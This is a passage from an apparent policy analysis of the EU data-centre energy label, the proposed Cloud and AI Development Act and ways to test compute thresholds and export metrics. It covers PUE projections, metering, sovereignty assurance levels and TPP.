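The EU's label for data centres may soon affect which sites get built. Linklaters expects public buyers to use it in procurement and lenders to use it to decide what counts as green finance. It also reports that the Commission intends to use the rating in the EU taxonomy, the list of activities that investors may call sustainable, and in assessments under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act.

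The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) on 3 June 2026 to strengthen Europe's cloud and AI industry. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, it aims to triple data centre capacity in five to seven years. The proposal was still going through the legislature when the European Parliament updated its briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), on 18 November. Several European groups support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory.

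Under the proposal, member states would set up acceleration zones for data centres. Arthur Cox's *EU tech sovereignty package implications* explains that they would use the indicators from the Energy Efficiency Directive when setting sustainability requirements in these zones. The Commission could also designate some sites as strategic projects. Digital Watch reported that the most sustainable new sites might get faster approval.

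A planning authority decides before the site is built, when the only available PUE is a projection from the developer seeking the permit. A developer could project a PUE of 1.15, win fast approval as a class A site and then run at 1.4, in class D. The label would eventually show the worse figure, but only after the site was built. To address this, an authority could make part of the permit conditional on measured results, with an agreed penalty or a duty to improve the cooling.

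Measured results also cause problems near the boundaries between classes. Moving the meter to the racks raises the example site's PUE by 0.02, and the same increase would put a site at 1.24 into class C. That difference is too small to justify refusing a loan. A bank or procurement office could ask for the PUE itself, along with the metering point, and treat values within a few hundredths as equal.

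The EU may not insist on any of this. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on a leaked draft of a voluntary agreement to speed up data centre expansion. Sustainability also competes with sovereignty in the same act, under which public bodies would assess cloud services against four levels of sovereignty assurance. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) finds that these rules would probably preserve the status quo instead of reducing dependence on foreign providers. Lawmakers are pushing for less dependence, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). A public buyer could end up with a sovereignty level and an energy class for a service, but no comparable measure of its uptime or throughput.

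### Tests that would show whether the law can rely on them

Regulators could start by giving several independent teams the same logs, model description and data totals for a few completed training runs and asking each team to calculate the compute used. If the results were within about 10% of one another, the Commission could tighten its 30% margin. If they differed by a factor of two, it would need a stricter method before fining anyone for failing to notify. The trial should include a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, a distilled model, and one trained partly with AI-run experiments, because the present rules are weakest for these cases.

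The teams should then try again without the developer's help, using chip purchases, the cloud company's bills and the site's electricity meters. These records can give an upper limit and sometimes a plausible range. They would also show how much a developer could hide by splitting a run among several providers.

Agreement on how to count training compute would not show that the threshold covers the right models. To check that, the AI Office could compare models' training compute with their results on capability tests, including models just below the threshold. It began collecting information from providers in August 2026 and could publish the comparison without naming them. If many models below 10²⁵ performed as well on dangerous tasks as those above it, raising the threshold would be a mistake, however much paperwork it saved. If almost none did, France and Germany would have a good case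 for raising it.

The arithmetic behind the export measure, total processing performance (TPP), is already easy to verify. Researchers could instead check how well TPP predicts actual speed by running common AI tasks on chips with similar TPP. Judging by the H20, the chips' speeds would probably differ a lot for running finished models and less for training. Large differences would support the newer practice of also considering memory bandwidth, and would be a reason not to allocate chips to countries by TPP alone.

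The useful evidence on the label will come from sites that join while under construction. By about 2030, some of them should have both a projected PUE and two years of readings. If most come within 0.05 of their projection, planners can reasonably use the design figure. If sites typically miss by a whole label class, permits should depend on measured PUE instead. Auditors would need to check a sample of the meters, since an operator whose loan or permit depends on the readings has more reason to report a low PUE than one that only fills in a form.
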